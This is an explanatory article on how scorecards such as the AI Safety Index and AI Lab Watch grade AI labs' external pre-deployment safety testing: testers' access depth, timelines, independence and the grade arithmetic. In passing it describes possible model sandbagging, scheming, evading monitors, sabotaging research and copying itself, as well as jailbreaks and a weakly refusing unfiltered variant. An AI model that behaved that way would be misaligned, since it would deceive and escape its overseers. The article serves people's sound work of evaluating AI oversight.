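# Scorecards that rate AI labs' external safety testing

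## What do AI safety scorecards rate, and what counts as external testing?

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison in which an outside group gives AI companies grades or percentages for their safety practices. The companies, usually called labs, develop the most capable general-purpose models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals in the United States, China and Europe. Scorecards cover topics from whistleblower policies to military contracts, and they often rate whether a lab lets outsiders test a new model for dangers before the public can use it.

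That item is meant to address a conflict of interest. A lab designs and runs the safety tests of its own models and decides what to publish, and a bad result can delay a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest of the scorecards, says this tempts labs to under-report alarming results and to choose lenient testing conditions.

External pre-deployment testing means safety tests that people outside the lab run on a model before its public release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also counts independence as part of external testing, so it looks at both whether a lab gave testers access and how freely they could work and publish.

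### One test from start to finish

OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, access to its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and released the model on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, eighteen days after getting access and four days before launch.

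SecureBio received several variants of the same model. Some had the full safeguards of the public product. Another lacked the system-level classifiers, which are programs outside the model that screen for dangerous biology. An unreleased "railfree" variant had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. It resembles a helpful-only model, the field's term for a version without the training to refuse harmful requests. Testers want such versions because they learn very little from a refusal about what a model could do if someone got past it. Access depth is the general term for how much testers can reach, from the ordinary filtered product up to a model's internal workings.

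SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability from earlier models and no distinct jump. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, although earlier pre-release models in the same condition had refused more. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI changed the model before launch and supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in an inner layer of protection. SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report on December 2.

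Some external tests have lasted three weeks or less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that collects dates from published reports, lists three weeks for one evaluator's work on GPT-5, two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an older account by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives rough durations for different kinds of test. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Deep probing by experts, or studies of whether people perform harmful tasks better with a model's help, can take several weeks, so a short testing window rules out some kinds of test.

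Testers may also never see the version that is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI replied that its own red-teaming campaigns, in which people try to break the safeguards, had confirmed the fix. Pre-deployment testing also cannot answer some questions, however long it lasts. The evaluator METR (2026), writing about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the possibility that further training merely teaches models to evade the systems that monitor them. It argued that checking this requires deep access to a lab's internal systems, which traditional pre-deployment testing does not provide.

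The definition treats "deployment" as public release, but a lab's own staff may already be using the model widely by then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal deployment. Releases can also come in stages. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. Tests during such a preview take place before general release but after some customers have the model.

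### The testers who recur

A small group of organizations does much of this work, and their names appear in nearly every comparison of labs.

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the British government's technology department. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured, with cyber safeguards disabled, whether models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.
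- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department. It tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities.
- METR studies what models can do autonomously, sometimes in partnership with a lab and sometimes without the lab's involvement.
- Apollo Research looks for strategic deception, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.
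- SecureBio tests biological capabilities and the safeguards around them.
- Irregular tests hacking ability.

Outside assessors differ in their financial ties to the labs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and usage credits. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment that doesn't depend on their results, and some decline it. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, but not Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular.

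Whether results are published is also negotiable. SecureBio's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra is among the more open examples. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from the pre-release period are covered by a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval before publication, and that some evaluators, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private. METR considers it valuable that labs can share technical details with outsiders in confidence.

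### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the information used in scorecards comes from labs' safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out in advance how a lab will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a particular model and gives the lab's account of the tests and their results.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first safety framework to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. The names vary. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

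Most of these frameworks use "if-then" rules. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR analyzed, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then commits to hold the model back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Judging whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice requires tests, and outsiders could take part in them if the framework gives them a role.

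The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the same scheme. It lists chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, AI self-improvement capabilities, safeguards, and the company's internal use of the model. Within the capability chapters, evaluations are grouped by the threshold they relate to. Outside testers' findings often reach the public through such cards. OpenAI either agrees on the excerpts with the testers or writes them with the testers' input, but it has the final say on what the card includes.

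The law has begun to cover both documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation of it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It also requires a report with each new model that summarizes how far third-party evaluators were involved. A lab could presumably satisfy the reporting rule by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or reasonable efforts fail to find an evaluator.

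### Tests, reviews and audits

People use "external evaluation" loosely for at least three different activities, and a lab can do well at one while neglecting the others.

An outside test of a model shows what the model can do and what it will refuse. For example, SecureBio ran its own benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls this function "robustness" because outsiders examine a safety claim with methods different from the lab's.

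An outside review of a lab's own tests examines the lab's evidence and reasoning. Reviewers may rerun the lab's evaluations to check the results. They may ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology, or whether a hacking exercise measures offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. They may also check the argument that leads from the test results to the decision to release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation", and the Future of Life Institute rates it under a separate indicator, independent review of safety evaluations. Such review matters because internal teams typically carry out the assessments that a framework calls for, and outside testing on biology doesn't show whether the lab's own cyber evaluations are trustworthy.

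An audit checks whether a lab follows its safety framework, so it could confirm that the lab ran every test it had promised without establishing whether the tests were any good. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028, to check whether they have met their framework obligations under the act. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of what the lab published, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

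Even careful scorecards mix these categories slightly. The Future of Life Institute separates tests from reviews, but it cites the Illinois audit, which concerns compliance, as the relevant legal standard for reviews. Labs also hire outside specialists to help build their evaluations, a fourth activity that is easily mistaken for testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and describes it as less about checking safety claims than about adding expertise or staff. Meta's entry for external testing in the 2026 Index includes firms that helped with threat modeling and experimental design. That work is useful, but at least part of it looks closer to consulting than to an independent check.

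### Who publishes the scorecards

Three scorecards compare labs' safety practices and have been published in more than one version. Their makers hope that public ranking will push labs to improve.

| Scorecard | Run by | Since | Labs covered | Evidence | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | December 2024 | Nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports and labs' survey answers | July 2026, with evidence to June 3 |
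| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a French nonprofit | October 2024 | Twelve labs with a published framework, as of December 2025 | Promises in safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, an individual researcher | April 2024 | A selection of leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Public information about what labs do | September 15, 2025 |

The evidence column matters most for external testing. Stelling and colleagues, whose study came out of SaferAI, score what a lab's framework commits it to do, and they list as a limitation that practice may differ from the documents. A lab that regularly invites testers but has never promised to would get little credit from them. The risk assessment part of the AI Safety Index instead covers assessments that labs have carried out and leaves out stated commitments. The two scorecards can therefore rate the same lab differently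 without either being wrong.

All three scorecards have changed over time. The AI Safety Index covered seven labs in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, eight in the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 and nine in July 2026, when five of them answered its survey. SaferAI first graded six companies on their red-teaming and their strategies for modeling and reducing risk, according to TIME's article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*; its later ratings covered only their frameworks. AI Lab Watch began without funding or institutional backing, as Stein-Perlman explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, and its last update was more than a year ago. Stein-Perlman's companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, stopped at about the same time.

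Several newer rankings have similar names but rate models rather than labs' external testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a Safety Index on December 1 that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The research group FAR.AI ranked four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards. These rankings are themselves a kind of outside testing, but a model could rank first even if its developer had allowed no outside testing before launch.

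## How does the AI Safety Index grade external testing?

The AI Safety Index has no separate grade for external testing. Reviewers give each lab one letter grade for how it assesses risk, and the evidence on its outside testers is part of what they consider. That grade makes up a sixth of the lab's overall grade. The headline grades combine a lab's treatment of its testers with dozens of other practices, so only the evidence tables at the back of the report show that treatment separately.

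### From evidence to a published letter

The Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. Each covers one practice or result, such as whether a lab offers a bug bounty or how its model does on a safety benchmark. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. External testing belongs to Risk Assessment, which has the same six indicators as in December 2025.

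Staff begin with desk research, collecting system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, interviews with lab leaders, press reports and assessments by independent research groups. They prefer a lab's own documents to secondary reporting, but sometimes use investigative journalism for information a lab has not disclosed. For Risk Assessment, they look at one flagship model per lab, such as GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, so the evidence on each lab's external testing mostly concerns that model.

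On April 20, 2026, the institute emailed the nine labs a survey of 35 questions, most of them multiple choice with room for comments. Labs could skip questions, and the institute warned them to leave out confidential information because it would publish every answer after the grading. Five labs replied. Participation in the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so a lab that ignores the survey can score lower there and also in Risk Assessment, where reviewers will have less to read about its testers.

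The staff then arrange everything into one grading sheet per domain. For each indicator, the sheet has a definition, a short argument for why the practice matters, the relevant laws and standards, and a column of evidence for each lab. In the table on external testing, the entries for the labs with the most evidence have recurring headings: scope, access, security and privacy, independence, and timeline. Extracts from the EU's Code of Practice and from California, New York and Illinois laws appear beside them. The institute provides these extracts as context and doesn't base grading thresholds on them. It also summarizes Chinese regulation for the reviewers, since Chinese labs work under state rules and technical standards more than under public voluntary pledges. The summary for Risk Assessment is short because China has no binding national rules on frontier risks.

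Seven reviewers received the sheets and survey answers on June 3, 2026. They include machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, so any given letter grade may come from fewer than seven people. The Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

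Each reviewer gives each lab a letter grade in each domain, with an optional plus or minus, and may add a brief justification. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can give the most weight to external testing and another to the quality of the lab's own biology tests.

The Index then converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain to get the domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

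The institute appears to round down when it converts numbers back to letters. In the Future of Life Institute's published score table, Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, although it is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because it falls just short of 2.3. The institute seems to round domain scores down too. OpenAI's six published domain letters average 2.10, well below its overall score, which makes sense if each domain score lost a fraction in rounding.

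Rounding matters for external testing because the institute publishes domain results only as letters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads the domain, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI's unpublished numerical score must therefore be higher than the other two, by anything up to almost 0.4 of a grade point.

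### The three indicators about outsiders

Of the six Risk Assessment indicators, three concern outsiders and three concern a lab's internal work: its dangerous-capability evaluations, its effort to draw out a model's full abilities, and its controlled trials of whether people do harmful tasks better with the model's help.

The definition of pre-deployment external safety testing covers both access before release and the testers' independence. The Future of Life Institute divides independence into four dimensions: institutional affiliation, methodological autonomy, access autonomy and publication freedom.

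The definition doesn't explain each of the four terms, but the evidence the institute collects roughly indicates what they mean.

- Institutional affiliation presumably covers who the testers are, what qualifies them and whether the lab pays them.
- Methodological autonomy concerns the tests that the lab permits, and so whether testers can choose their own questions and methods.
- Access autonomy concerns how much of the model testers can reach and for how long.
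- Publication freedom is the testers' ability to publish their findings independently of the lab.

A lab can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, it might give a respected firm a helpful-only model for a month but forbid it to publish. The institute tells reviewers to judge how comprehensive the evaluations are, how deep the evaluators' access is and how autonomous they are. It has no formula for combining the dimensions, so reviewers decide how to weigh them.

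The indicator for independent review of safety evaluations covers outside checks of a lab's own tests and the conclusions it draws from them. The institute looks for the reviewers' credentials and conflicts of interest, their access to data and logs, their right to repeat or extend the tests, and whether the findings are published unredacted. The July 2026 sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine labs, so the indicator could lower every lab's grade in this edition but couldn't distinguish between labs.

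Bug bounties pay or publicly credit outside researchers for finding flaws and reporting them responsibly. The institute mainly counts flaws in a model's behavior, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) or ways to extract its training data, and gives less weight to conventional software bugs. OpenAI, for example, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biology challenge. Participants often test a product that is already public, and the EU's Code of Practice mentions bounties as a form of monitoring after release. Bounties are a useful second line of defense, but they can't help a lab decide whether to launch a model.

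Some evidence about outsiders' involvement also counts in domains other than Risk Assessment. Existential Safety has an indicator for supporting external safety research, which includes giving researchers access to models. Safety Frameworks, which uses criteria from SaferAI, covers independent oversight as described in the lab's policy. A lab that gives academics access to its models but doesn't give it to pre-release testers could therefore gain credit in Existential Safety but not in Risk Assessment.

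### What each letter requires

The institute gives reviewers a description of each letter grade so that they grade labs against a fixed standard rather than against each other. For Risk Assessment, every description except F's combines three criteria that don't necessarily go together.

| Grade | The assessments | Outside involvement | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and state of the art, with strong validity and reproducibility | Strong independent review | No serious harm potential |
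| B | Robust, with good validity and elicitation | Limited external review | Well controlled |
| C | Partial, with uneven validity or elicitation | Little external input | Mostly controlled |
| D | Fragmented, with weak validity and elicitation | No external review | Poorly controlled |
| F | No credible assessment | No separate description | Uncontrolled |

"Validity" here means that a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. "Elicitation" means getting a model to show everything it can do.

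The AI Safety Index requires strong independent review only for an A. A lab can get a B with only limited external review, and a C with little outside input of any kind.

The term "external review" is also ambiguous. It could mean any scrutiny by outsiders, including tests of the model, or only the checking of a lab's own evaluations. On the narrow reading, none of the nine labs had any in 2026, which matches the description of a D. Three of them still got a C+, so the reviewers must have given credit for outside tests or let the labs' internal work make up for the missing review. Their published comments suggest they noticed it was missing. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and another that Google DeepMind had no formal audit.

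In the last column, an A requires that there be no potential for serious harm, which depends more on the model and its safeguards than on how well anyone tested them. A lab with a very capable model could give testers everything they ask for and still struggle to meet that condition. Also, none of the grade descriptions covers a lab with excellent outside testing but fragmentary tests of its own. Reviewers have to decide such cases for themselves.

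### The survey questions as a ladder

Public documents often leave out the terms on which testers worked, so the institute asks labs about them directly. It first asks whether the lab commissioned independent organizations to test its most capable public model, before release, for the dangers it considers a priority. Labs that answer yes list their testers and the risks they examined, while the others skip the rest of that block of questions.

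Most of the later questions have answers that can be ordered from worst to best. The clearest ladder is access depth, which has five rungs:

1. The standard programming interface with the usual filters. Testers see roughly what a paying customer sees.
2. The same interface with the safety filters off. The lab's screening programs no longer intervene, but the model itself may still refuse.
3. A helpful-only model, or a base model that has not yet had safety training, also without filters.
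4. A fine-tuning interface without safety checks. Testers can train the model further, for instance to bring out a hidden ability or to see how easily its safeguards come off.
5. Direct access to the model's weights or activations, which are its learned parameters and the values it computes as it runs. Testers can read and alter them.

SecureBio's "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be close to the third rung, which was also the highest that any lab reported in its 2026 answers. The EU's Code of Practice lists activations among its examples of what adequate access can include, so the fourth and fifth rungs may be less ambitious than they look. No rung covers access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), though such access is valuable. OpenAI mentioned it in the comment box.

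The institute asks each lab for the highest level of access it gave any tester. A lab that gave one organization a helpful-only model and five others the ordinary product would report level three, as would a lab that gave all six the helpful-only model.

In the survey, labs likewise report only the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had. The options are less than one week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI answered more than two weeks, although SecureBio had only eight days with that model. Most testers may have had less time than the lab reports, so a reviewer who treats the answer as typical could rate the lab too generously.

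The options on publication are harder to rank, and a lab may select several. In the most open ones, testers can publish after release without the lab's approval, or the lab promises in advance to print an independently written report in its model card without redactions. In the next most open, the lab reviews and perhaps redacts the testers' report before either the testers or the lab publishes it. A less open option is for the lab to write its own summary of what testers found, and the least open is to keep the findings internal.

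OpenAI selected five of these arrangements, including freedom to publish without approval. Only its comment makes clear that this freedom doesn't extend to results from before the release. The multiple-choice answer alone would have made OpenAI's pre-deployment testing look much better.

Query limits cap how often testers may use the model. The options are no limits, higher limits than customers get, the same limits, or lower ones. Limits matter most for automated testing, where a program may send thousands of prompts, and for jailbreaking, where an attack may succeed only after many attempts. Even a tester with deep access could run out of queries before finding anything if the limit is low.

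Another question is whether the lab keeps logs of testers' prompts and the model's answers. Testers have reason to object, because a lab that sees their private test questions could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure what the model had memorized. Signatories of the EU's Code commit not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analyzing inputs and outputs without the testers' express permission. Some sharing can still help, since a lab can fix a weakness faster if it sees the prompt that exposed it. Google DeepMind said that it kept no logs but that testers sent it prompts and responses where both sides had agreed to this.

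In the next part of the survey, on internal deployment, labs say whether outside tests finished before or after the model was broadly deployed inside the company. The institute calls a deployment broad when many teams can use the model for normal work, rather than just the few teams developing or testing it. Labs can choose an intermediate answer if their outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and hacking ability all came before broad internal use, even if other tests came later. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test, and scheming is the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. These abilities could cause trouble inside the company before any customer has access, for example if a model sabotages research or copies itself to another machine.

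Labs also report whether they released the same version of the model that went through their final round of safety evaluations and, if they changed it afterward, whether the model's documentation describes the changes. This only partly addresses the problem of testers examining one version while the public gets another, because the question covers evaluations under the lab's safety framework. Outside testers may have worked on an even earlier checkpoint.

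Blank answers are a recurring problem with all these ladders. Anthropic replied to the survey but left the questions on access depth and duration blank, so the staff filled in what they could from its system card. The institute has no rule for how reviewers should treat a blank. Z.ai stated that it had commissioned no external testing, and the sheet records no public mention of any for DeepSeek. Both got an F in Risk Assessment, so Z.ai's openness didn't visibly help it, though those grades also reflected other evidence.

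### Separating testing from independence

The main change to the survey in 2026 is that labs now describe three aspects of their relationship with each testing organization they list: financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency. The survey doesn't define these terms further. A fee would be an obvious financial tie, and a shared board member would be a governance tie. A testing firm that gets much of its income from one lab would be commercially dependent on it, even if each fee was modest.

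The change followed complaints from the previous panel, reported by the Future of Life Institute, that external reviewers were not truly independent. The December 2025 edition, which that panel reviewed, also recommended that Google DeepMind avoid choosing testers selectively and paying them.

Separate answers let the institute count all the outside testing a lab arranges and also judge how independent the testers are. This is sensible because counting only unpaid testers would make a lab that hired four specialist firms look the same as one that hired nobody, while counting every tester equally would make a contractor look as independent as a government institute.

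The Future of Life Institute did not apply the distinction throughout, however. The opening question still describes independent organizations as ones with no financial or governance ties to the company. A lab that read this strictly would leave out its paid testers, and its answer to the follow-up question about testers' ties would then add little. OpenAI didn't read it that way. It listed six organizations and described all of them as free of governance ties, but only three as free of financial ties, and the same three as free of commercial dependency. Google DeepMind described a general process for checking its testers' independence but didn't report on each tester, so a reviewer can't compare the two labs on this point.

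In its summary of the Risk Assessment grades, the institute says that payment from developers limits the independence of external testing, and it names OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies say that payment never depends on what testers conclude. Illinois's audit law is more lenient about fees than the Index's reviewers, since it lets a developer pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome.

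Both positions have merit. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the lab, even if the current fee is guaranteed. But skilled testing is expensive, and if labs don't pay for it, governments or donors must. Unpaid testers also aren't always more open. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, while SecureBio, which OpenAI did not list as free of financial ties, has published its findings in detail. Financial independence and freedom to publish don't always go together, which is a good reason to record them separately.

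### How much external testing can move a grade

Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can calculate exactly how much external testing contributes to the overall grade. If every reviewer weighted the six Risk Assessment indicators equally, pre-deployment testing would make up one sixth of that domain. The domain is one sixth of the overall grade, so the indicator would be worth 1/36 of the total, or about 2.8%.

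The same assumption applied to the other domains gives the following shares.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of the overall grade per indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

An indicator counts for more when its domain contains fewer indicators, regardless of its importance. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the three together make up 12.5% of the overall grade. The three indicators on outside review, outside testing and bug bounties make up 8.3%. Whistleblowing therefore counts for 1.5 times as much as all outside scrutiny of models. This ratio follows from the number of indicators in each domain, and the institute probably didn't choose it deliberately.

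If a lab went from F to A on pre-deployment testing and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by about 0.11 (4.0 divided by 36). In the July 2026 ranking, that gain would lift only Alibaba Cloud (0.87) past the lab above it, Z.ai (0.88). Every other lab is at least 0.14 behind the one above it.

Even an A in Risk Assessment wouldn't move OpenAI into first place. Raising its grade from C+ (2.3) to A (4.0) would add 1.7 points in one of six domains, or about 0.28 to its overall score. OpenAI (2.28) trails first-place Anthropic (2.66) by 0.38. The gain would probably be smaller, since a C+ may stand for any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7. At the upper end of that range, it would be about 0.22.

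Small gains can change a company's letter grade more easily than its rank. OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+ overall, so raising its external testing grade by one full letter would probably close the gap. xAI has 0.65 and needs 0.70 for a D-. If reviewers currently give it no credit for external testing, a C on that indicator would add about 0.06 and lift the company out of the failing grades. The new grade would matter for publicity, even though the underlying score would hardly have changed.

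These figures assume equal weights, but reviewers' actual weights may be very different. If all the reviewers in the domain gave half the weight to pre-deployment testing, it would make up a twelfth of the overall grade, and going from F to A would add 0.33. If they all ignored it, it would have no effect. Reviewers can explain their weighting in an optional comment, but the institute publishes only selected remarks. Only the domain's share of the overall grade is fixed, at a sixth, so outside testing can account for at most about 17% of a lab's grade.

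## How did AI Lab Watch and other trackers score outside access?

AI Lab Watch described in some detail what good access for outside evaluators would look like, while the AI Safety Index leaves that largely to its reviewers. Stein-Perlman, who ran the site alone, stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so its scores describe the labs as of mid-2025. Other trackers have covered other aspects of outside testing, such as whether a lab discloses who its testers were and on what terms they worked.

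### Categories and weights

Stein-Perlman collected actions that labs could take to improve safety, then used public information to score how far each lab had taken them. These criteria fell into seven categories. Each criterion and category was weighted by how much it mattered for safety at the time and how informative it was. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores on July 13, 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
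|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
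| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The overall score is a weighted average. Anthropic's 44% in risk assessment added about 12 points to its overall score, and its 68% in boosting safety research added another 9.5. These two categories made up roughly three-quarters of the overall score for each of the three leading labs.

Outside access matters most in two of AI Lab Watch's categories, boosting safety research and risk assessment. Boosting safety research explicitly covered deep model access for external researchers. Sharing a model with outside evaluators before release presumably belonged to risk assessment, which was about finding out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The two categories had a combined weight of 41%, but the front page gave no separate percentage for outside access, and both covered much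 else. For instance, a lab could do well in boosting safety research by publishing its own work. In *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Stein-Perlman credited Anthropic with mentoring outsiders and giving some of them free use of its models, but found that only one outside researcher had deep access.

By the last update, OpenAI scored 34% in risk assessment, and Meta and xAI had risen from 1% to 6%. Such small changes are not very meaningful, since the scores and weights were, according to Stein-Perlman, largely judgment calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman announced a complete rebuild of the site and described the site as mostly a collection of information.

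### What counted as good access

Stein-Perlman's standard is based on the idea that evaluators should get deeper access than users will. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues for this separately for two kinds of threat.

One risk is that a customer misuses the released product. An evaluator with somewhat better access than customers can more easily bring out a dangerous ability, so if the evaluator fails, that is decent evidence that customers will fail too. If the evaluator had only the ordinary product, failure may just mean that the filters worked for a week or two, and a determined attacker with more time might still get past them.

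The other threat is that someone steals the model's weights or the lab publishes them. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and retrain the model, so an evaluator needs similarly deep access to find out what that person could do.

Stein-Perlman turned this into a checklist in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. Before deploying a model, a lab should give access to evaluators including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes. At a minimum, the evaluators should get a helpful-only model with no safety filters or other protections running while it answers. Good fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tools for training the model further count as a bonus. The lab should also let evaluators publish their results, and ideally it should use those results in its own risk assessment.

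The minimum in this checklist corresponds to the third of five levels in the AI Safety Index survey, and the bonus corresponds to the fourth. No lab reported a level above the third in 2026, so the minimum was demanding for its time but achievable.

This part of the checklist doesn't specify how long evaluators should have, which is a gap. An evaluator could get a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune it and freedom to publish, but only three days to test it.

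### The 2024 finding

Stein-Perlman wrote the 2024 post on external evaluators to correct a common belief in the AI safety community that METR routinely got access to models before their release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, but seemed to have had no special access since then.

The post counted only cases where a lab gave an outside organization access to a model before deployment so that the organization could run its own evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI were not doing this at the time, and their last known cases were Claude 2 and GPT-4. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI. Both models had their safety training, 1.0 Ultra also had its filters on, and testers could not fine-tune either model. Stein-Perlman called this sharing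 minimal.

Meta and Microsoft appear in the post only for external red-teaming, which Stein-Perlman didn't count. Counting it would have made the labs look much better, since Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported it, and Microsoft said it was building up its capacity.

Stein-Perlman left out red-teaming because it usually means several subject experts each probing a model in an open-ended way for about ten hours. An evaluation organization specializes in drawing out capabilities and brings standardized tests that took perhaps 10,000 hours to develop. The point seems right, though the two figures aren't really comparable, because one is time spent with the model and the other is preparation. A biologist who spends a day with a chatbot may never find the prompts or tools that would reveal what it can do, and the results are hard to compare with those for the next model.

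The post also shows a weakness of relying on public information. Its first version missed the tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google had described them in a technical report. Stein-Perlman added them after a reader pointed them out. Confidential tests would have been even harder to find.

Labs had some reasons for caution. Giving outsiders early access to a model raises the risk of leaks about products and release dates, and Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but didn't see why it would be hard to give ordinary API access to a version without filters or harmlessness training.

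The finding is now out of date, since OpenAI alone named six outside testing organizations in its 2026 survey answers. The post is still a useful baseline for how little outside testing was happening a year after METR's first tests.

### Checking the labs' own claims

On his companion site, AI Safety Claims, Stein-Perlman compared labs' statements about dangerous capabilities with the published results of their own tests. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, which announced the site, gave admittedly cherry-picked examples. In one, OpenAI stated that its models don't meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but didn't justify the conclusion.

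In another post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman wanted labs to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds. No mechanism existed to show that a lab had run its tests well or drawn sensible conclusions from them. Outside evaluations sometimes suggested stronger capabilities than the lab's own tests did. That is a good argument for outside testing, because even an honest lab will underestimate the danger if it fails to draw out a model's abilities.

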